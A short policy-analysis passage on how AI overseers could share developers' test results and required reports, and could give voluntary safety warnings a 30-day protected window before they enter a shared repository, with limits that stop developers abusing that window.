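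Overseers can treat different kinds of information differently. A developer can't withhold the results of a test that AISI ran itself, though it could refuse access next time. It also can't lawfully withhold reports that a statute requires. The gain from sharing these results and reports probably outweighs the loss. The same is true of answers to common questions, if the developer knows who will read them.

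Voluntary warnings need more protection. A developer could give a warning to a single overseer, which would keep it out of the repository for, say, 30 days while the developer fixed the flaw, and then file a summary. If this cut the number of warnings lost from ten a year to two, the repository would be worthwhile as long as exposing a contradiction was worth more than half as much as receiving a warning.

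A developer could abuse this protection by calling everything a voluntary warning, so the delay should not apply to anything the law requires the developer to report, or to a danger that could hurt people within the 30 days. If the warning contradicts an answer already in the repository, the overseer should give the developer a few days to correct that answer, then tell the other members if it hasn't.
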